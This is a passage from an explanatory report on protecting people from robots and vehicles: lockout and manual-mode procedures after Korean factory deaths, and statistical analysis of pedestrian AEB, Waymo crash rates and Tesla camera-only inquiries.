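When each worker puts their own padlock on the switch before entering, the machine can't restart until everyone has come out and removed their lock. This protects a person even if no sensor detects them and their colleagues have forgotten them. In the 2026 Goseong case, the labour ministry found that nobody had applied locks or tags (최, 2026, *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*). The dead man's own padlock would have prevented the restart, but his regular job was driving a forklift, so he may never have learned the procedure.

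Korean rules require employers to stop a machine for maintenance and then either lock its starting device or put up a sign, according to 경향신문's *안전장치 해제된 사이···청년 하청노동자 또 숨졌다*. The sign is the weaker option because it works only if the person at the controls reads it. The article covers another death, in a metalworking machine in July 2026. There was reportedly no sign, and someone had disabled the interlock. The ministry had already announced surprise inspections of 1,000 high-risk factories for May 2026, after a series of maintenance accidents with robots and other machines (아시아투데이's *정부‘제조업 끼임사고 예방 총력 대응’…초고위험 사업장 점검*).

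Lockout doesn't suit every task. A technician can't test a sensor that has no power, or teach a robot a new path while its motors are off. For a sensor test like the one in Goseong, the technician may be able to isolate the motors and leave the sensor circuit live. If the arm has to move, the technician can use slow-speed manual mode.

In this mode the robot ignores its automatic program and moves only on the technician's command, at no more than 250 mm/s under ISO 10218. The technician also holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is held in its middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because people who panic may do either.

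The low speed mainly buys time. An arm half a metre away takes 2 s to reach the technician at 250 mm/s, compared with a quarter of a second at 2 m/s. It doesn't make a large robot harmless. In the spring model used earlier for contact forces, with the same stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a moving mass of 200 kg, the impact force is

F = 0.25 × √(200 × 25,000) ≈ 560 N

At 2 m/s the force would be about 4,500 N. The enabling switch protects the person holding it much better than it protects a colleague on the far side of the robot, who needs their own switch.

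Some faults appear only at full speed, so technicians sometimes have to watch the automatic cycle, as the worker who died in 2018 did. They can do this safely from outside the fence or through a camera.

Lockout and manual mode work without a classifier, but only if workers use them, and the Korean figures suggest that they often don't. A jam may take seconds to clear, while a full lockout takes minutes and stops production. One factory owner told 세계일보 that accidents happen when workers alter safety devices to keep the line running. Employers can make lockout easier by putting the switch next to the door and allowing time for it in production targets.

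### Near misses and missing data

US employers must report deaths to the regulator, OSHA, as well as injuries that lead to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. These records omit near misses, such as a robot mistaking a worker for a cart but stopping a few centimetres away, and false alarms that stop the line. Without counts of both, nobody can calculate how often a detector fails or how often another safeguard compensates for the failure.

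Even recorded injuries have been hard to find because the US classification of injury causes had no separate code for robots. Layne and Suresh et al. both had to search for words such as "robot" and then read each description, which in Ohio was one to three sentences long. Layne believes the search missed some deaths. Suresh et al. add that some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

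Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. This would help investigators establish whether the robot had a learned detector. To find out whether the detector had mislabelled the worker, investigators would also need the robot's data from the seconds before the injury, including its detections, speed and operating mode, and whether the door was open.

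## Crash and injury statistics from vehicles in use

Car crashes are better documented than robot injuries. US police reports often include each vehicle's identification number, which researchers can use to find out whether the car had pedestrian AEB. Waymo also publishes how far its driverless taxis travel, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Both sources suggest some protection for pedestrians, but neither includes the output of the cars' classifiers before a crash.

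### Comparing cars with and without AEB

Crash databases rarely contain each car's mileage, so researchers usually can't compare pedestrian crashes per mile. Instead, they use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses a second kind of crash, usually being hit from behind, as a proxy for distance driven. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) shouldn't affect how often a car is hit from behind, so a group of cars that is hit this way more often has presumably spent more time in traffic.

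The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, has done the largest studies. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It counted injury crashes in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian, a cyclist, or someone using a scooter or wheelchair.

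| Cars | Hit a person | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian AEB | 4,168 | 290,485 |
| Without pedestrian AEB | 12,883 | 660,072 |

The ratio between the two groups is

(4,168 / 290,485) / (12,883 / 660,072) = 0.0143 / 0.0195 = 0.74

PARTS estimated that AEB prevented 9% of these crashes (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, the lighting, the speed limit and the car's model year. The unadjusted estimate was 26%, so most of the raw difference seems to have causes other than AEB. One is that newer cars, which are more likely to have AEB, also crash less for other reasons.

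This adjustment is hardest for recent cars, because few of them lack AEB. PARTS measured how crash rates changed with model year among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, then assumed the trend continued to 2023. If it didn't, the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeated the analysis by severity:

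| Worst injury in the crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including possible injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Moderate or worse | 7.9% | 2.1% to 13.3% |
| Serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

Measured the same way, AEB cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. The gap is striking, even though one would expect a bigger effect for a car ahead, which is large, reflects radar well and usually stays in its lane.

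An earlier study, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), found a larger benefit for pedestrians. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury. The researchers compared cars of the same model with and without optional AEB. One of their analyses used crashes per insured vehicle year and controlled for the driver's age and sex, the state and the calendar year. Two earlier studies of this type, on General Motors and Toyota cars, had estimated reductions of 14% and 16%, but neither result was statistically significant.

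Comparing cars of the same model removes many differences in design. However, people who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, which would inflate the 27%. The PARTS figure covers many more models, but it includes cyclists and wheelchair users. Some of the systems may not have been designed to detect them, which would lower the estimate. A fair estimate from the two figures is a benefit of between a tenth and a quarter.

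Neither method shows whether the driver had switched AEB off. The choice of stand-in crash could also bias the results. If AEB sometimes brakes unnecessarily, other drivers may hit equipped cars from behind more often, which would make AEB look more effective than it is. A 5% increase in such crashes would create an apparent reduction of 1 − 1/1.05 = 4.8%, over half of the PARTS estimate for pedestrians.

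One check suggests that this distortion is small. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a study using the cars' actual mileage estimated a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, while the usual method estimated 48%. A distorted stand-in for mileage would have made the usual method's estimate the higher of the two. There is no such check for pedestrian crashes.

### Darkness, speed and turning

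Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may have no effect on pedestrian crash risk in some conditions, despite the average reduction. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022), an IIHS study, found no difference in risk between cars with and without AEB at night on roads without streetlights. It also found no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or higher, or when the car was turning.

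Darkness and high speed also caused problems in track tests. In a turn, a pedestrian may enter the camera's view late, and the software has to predict a curved path to determine whether the car will hit them.

PARTS found no significant difference in the share of crashes prevented by lighting, speed limit or intersection, but it could easily have missed one. The overall estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If half the crashes had happened in the dark, the margin would be about 7 points for each half and about 10 for the difference between them. PARTS would probably not have detected the difference if a system prevented 12% of crashes by day and 5% at night. It gives a lack of statistical power as a possible explanation for its findings.

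The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), instead checked whether cars with pedestrian AEB made up a larger share of crashes under some conditions than others, using 7,447 crashes that injured someone outside a car. A larger share could mean that the system works less well under those conditions. Lighting again made no significant difference, but the share was above average when the injured person was aged 15 to 19, or 65 and over.

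PARTS suggests that teenagers may behave in ways that give the sensors less time, but this is a guess. The finding is also weak evidence about AEB because the analysis had no comparison group for the injured person's age. A larger share could also arise if teenagers walk more often where people drive newer cars.

All these figures describe cars that are no longer new. The PARTS data stop at model year 2023, and the IIHS study is older. Cars did much better in AAA's night tests in 2025 than in 2019, so today's models may do better on dark streets than the cars in the IIHS study. PARTS's estimates were also higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for 2015 to 2019, though the difference was not statistically significant.

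National totals can't settle this either. CollisionWeek (2026) reports that US drivers killed 3,024 pedestrians in the first half of 2025, 11% fewer than a year earlier. Most of that fall must have had causes other than AEB, which spreads gradually as people replace old cars. If AEB prevents about a tenth of serious crashes, it could produce a fall of roughly that size in one year only if every car were equipped at once.

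### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo's own estimates of the effect are much larger. Waymo (2026) reports that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In an earlier paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found a reduction of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

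Waymo's data page gives mileage by area up to June 2026: 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. For crashes of all types that caused a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had about 3. Because a count of 3 is so small, the true reduction could be as low as about 85% or as high as 99%, assuming the figure for human drivers is right.

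The crash rate of human drivers is hard to calculate because they fail to report over half of their crashes and about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo, by contrast, had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA until the rules changed in June 2025. Waymo's researchers therefore add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, so the result depends on that estimate.

For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. From 1,692 records between July 2021 and December 2024, they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a human was driving. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 crashes to be serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a police call. In 64 of these,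 a Waymo car was driving with nobody at the wheel.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. Waymo's overall crash rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven little there.

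For pedestrians the study says far less, because it includes only one Waymo crash:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio of rates per mile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 18,723 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 11,198 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 11,234 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four pedestrian crashes in 50 million miles. It had one, which is encouraging, but the uncertainty interval runs from 97% fewer crashes than the human rate to 69% more. With so few crashes, the result also depends on which collisions are counted. Across all the companies, the researchers excluded 33 of 39 collisions with pedestrians as too minor to report. Counting one more for Waymo would have doubled its crash rate to 0.47 times the human rate.

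The result for pedestrians is compatible with Waymo's 92%, a ratio of 0.08. The result for cyclists is harder to reconcile with Waymo's 82%, a ratio of 0.18, which is below the IIHS interval. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because Waymo counted only crashes with injuries and the two studies corrected for unreported crashes differently. But they show how much the choice of benchmark can matter when crashes are rare.

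Repeating the IIHS study with Waymo's current mileage would be much more informative. In 271 million miles, human drivers would have about 23 police-reported pedestrian crashes. If Waymo's ratio stayed at 0.24, it would have five or six, few enough to show that its rate is lower. But Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### What critics object to

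Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that human drivers are too low a bar, and that police-reported crashes are an inconsistent measure because people decide which ones are worth reporting. Teoh and colleagues accept part of the first objection, agreeing that beating the human average does not make a car "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. But they defend the average because it reflects how people actually drive, which is the relevant comparison if a taxi replaces an ordinary driver. A comparison with a sober, attentive driver would show whether the car is as good as it should be, and Waymo's lead would be smaller.

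To address the second objection, they checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had judged too minor, so the method is rough but not arbitrary.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo and IIHS both address this by using human crashes from the same cities, but the two sets of crashes are only roughly comparable. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Collisions on slower streets are less severe, which favours Waymo, but these streets also tend to have more pedestrians, which counts against it.

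Another difference is that the car was empty in 48% of Waymo's crashes, so fewer people inside it could get hurt. This affects the headline injury figures but not the pedestrian figures, because someone crossing the road is equally exposed whether or not the taxi has a passenger.

Waymo told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that the IIHS results validate its earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes. That figure is close to IIHS's 81%, which is reassuring about the methods, but the two studies are not fully independent because both use Waymo's mileage and many of the same crashes.

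Other companies must report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates and make the same comparison. The study counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox.

### Why a crash rate can't identify the safeguard

Suppose one fleet has a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and no backup. Another has a detector that misses one in 1,000 and a backup that detects nine in ten of the pedestrians the detector misses. Both fleets fail to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, so they would have the same crash rate. But the second fleet relies on its backup to prevent 90% of the possible collisions, and if the backup failed, ten times as many pedestrians would go undetected.

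Driving slowly past parked cars or avoiding difficult streets could lower the crash rate just as well. Pedestrians could also lower it. If a car mislabels someone who then steps back onto the kerb, there is no crash, and the mistake isn't recorded in the statistics.

Many of the recorded crashes also provide little evidence about detection. Of the 20 reportable collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in the IIHS study, the driverless car was the striking vehicle in only three. A better classifier might not have prevented the other 17, in which the person ran or rode into the car or several vehicles were involved.

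The AEB statistics also don't show how much systems differ. An average reduction of 8.5% could come from every system preventing a few crashes, or from some preventing many and others none. The second possibility is plausible, because in Kidd and Spivey's track tests one car almost always stopped and two usually didn't. PARTS can't publish figures that would show which is true, because it combines carmakers' results to keep the companies anonymous.

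To measure a safeguard's contribution, a company would need to log what the main system had detected each time a backup or safety filter intervened, then simulate what the car would have done without the intervention. Dividing the number of collisions avoided by the total number of dangerous errors would give the share that the safeguard caught. The log would still omit errors that no layer noticed, so someone would also have to check a sample of ordinary driving by hand.

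### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to count, because they are so rare. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the "rule of three" gives the highest death rate that is still plausible:

upper limit (95% confidence) = 3 / n

The calculation for the factory detector applied the same rule to hours of operation.

Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an estimated 36,640 US road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, and more than 7,000 pedestrian deaths in a typical year. Together these figures imply about one pedestrian death per 476 million miles. The distances that a fleet would have to drive without killing a pedestrian are therefore:

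| To show a pedestrian death rate below | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The US average | 1.4 billion |
| Half the US average | 2.9 billion |
| A tenth of the US average | 14 billion |

Even if no pedestrian had died in Waymo's 271 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the national average. One death would raise the first distance in the table from 1.4 to about 2.3 billion miles, because the 3 in the formula would become 4.7. City streets have more pedestrian deaths per mile than the national average, which includes motorways, so a comparison limited to cities would need somewhat less driving.

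Waymo had no fatal crashes of any kind in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS data, but this is weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than human drivers'. Human drivers in the same areas would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, with a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none.

The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant. If a company updates its software every few weeks, its total mileage combines many versions of the car, and a fault introduced by one update could take hundreds of millions of miles to show up in the death rate. Less severe crashes reveal a problem sooner, but a system that avoids minor collisions well can still have a rare, deadly weakness.

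### Needless braking on the road

When a car brakes for no reason, there is usually no crash report, so most of the evidence comes from complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while driver-assistance features were on. It began investigating Honda Accords and CR-Vs the same month and widened that investigation to about three million cars in 2024. Tesla had already recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 because a software update could trigger false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking.

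Complaints give only a lower limit on how often needless braking happens. If the Teslas each drove 12,000 miles a year, they covered about 3.7 billion miles in those nine months, with one complaint per 10.6 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS data hit a pedestrian about once every 12 million miles. The rates are similar, but most drivers who experience needless braking never write to a regulator, and most needless braking hurts nobody. Weighing the harm from needless braking against the pedestrian crashes that AEB prevents is impossible without knowing how many events occur for each complaint.

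Rear-end collisions give a more direct measure, since sudden braking can cause them. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, according to Teoh and colleagues. The estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. It is still evidence against the idea that Waymo protects pedestrians by braking so often that it endangers the traffic behind. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, so they are better at avoiding causing these crashes than at avoiding being hit.

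### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras, and the company began removing radar from its new cars in 2021. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the software, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in which Teslas had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the software on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and whether it then responds appropriately.

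Tesla says that the software does not make the car autonomous, and that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict.

Disagreement between sensors is a problem, as the calculations for two and three detectors showed, but removing a sensor also removes a chance to notice what the cameras have missed. Low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, along with the driver who is supposed to be the backup. Radar would be largely unaffected, although it detects pedestrians less reliably than it detects cars.

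Four crashes are not enough evidence that camera-only cars are more dangerous in fog. Testing that would require comparing crash rates per mile in poor visibility for similar cars with and without radar. PARTS did not separate camera-only AEB from systems that combine a camera with radar, and Tesla was not among the nine carmakers in its 2025 studies. NHTSA now lists Tesla among the companies that have contributed data, so a later study could attempt the comparison.
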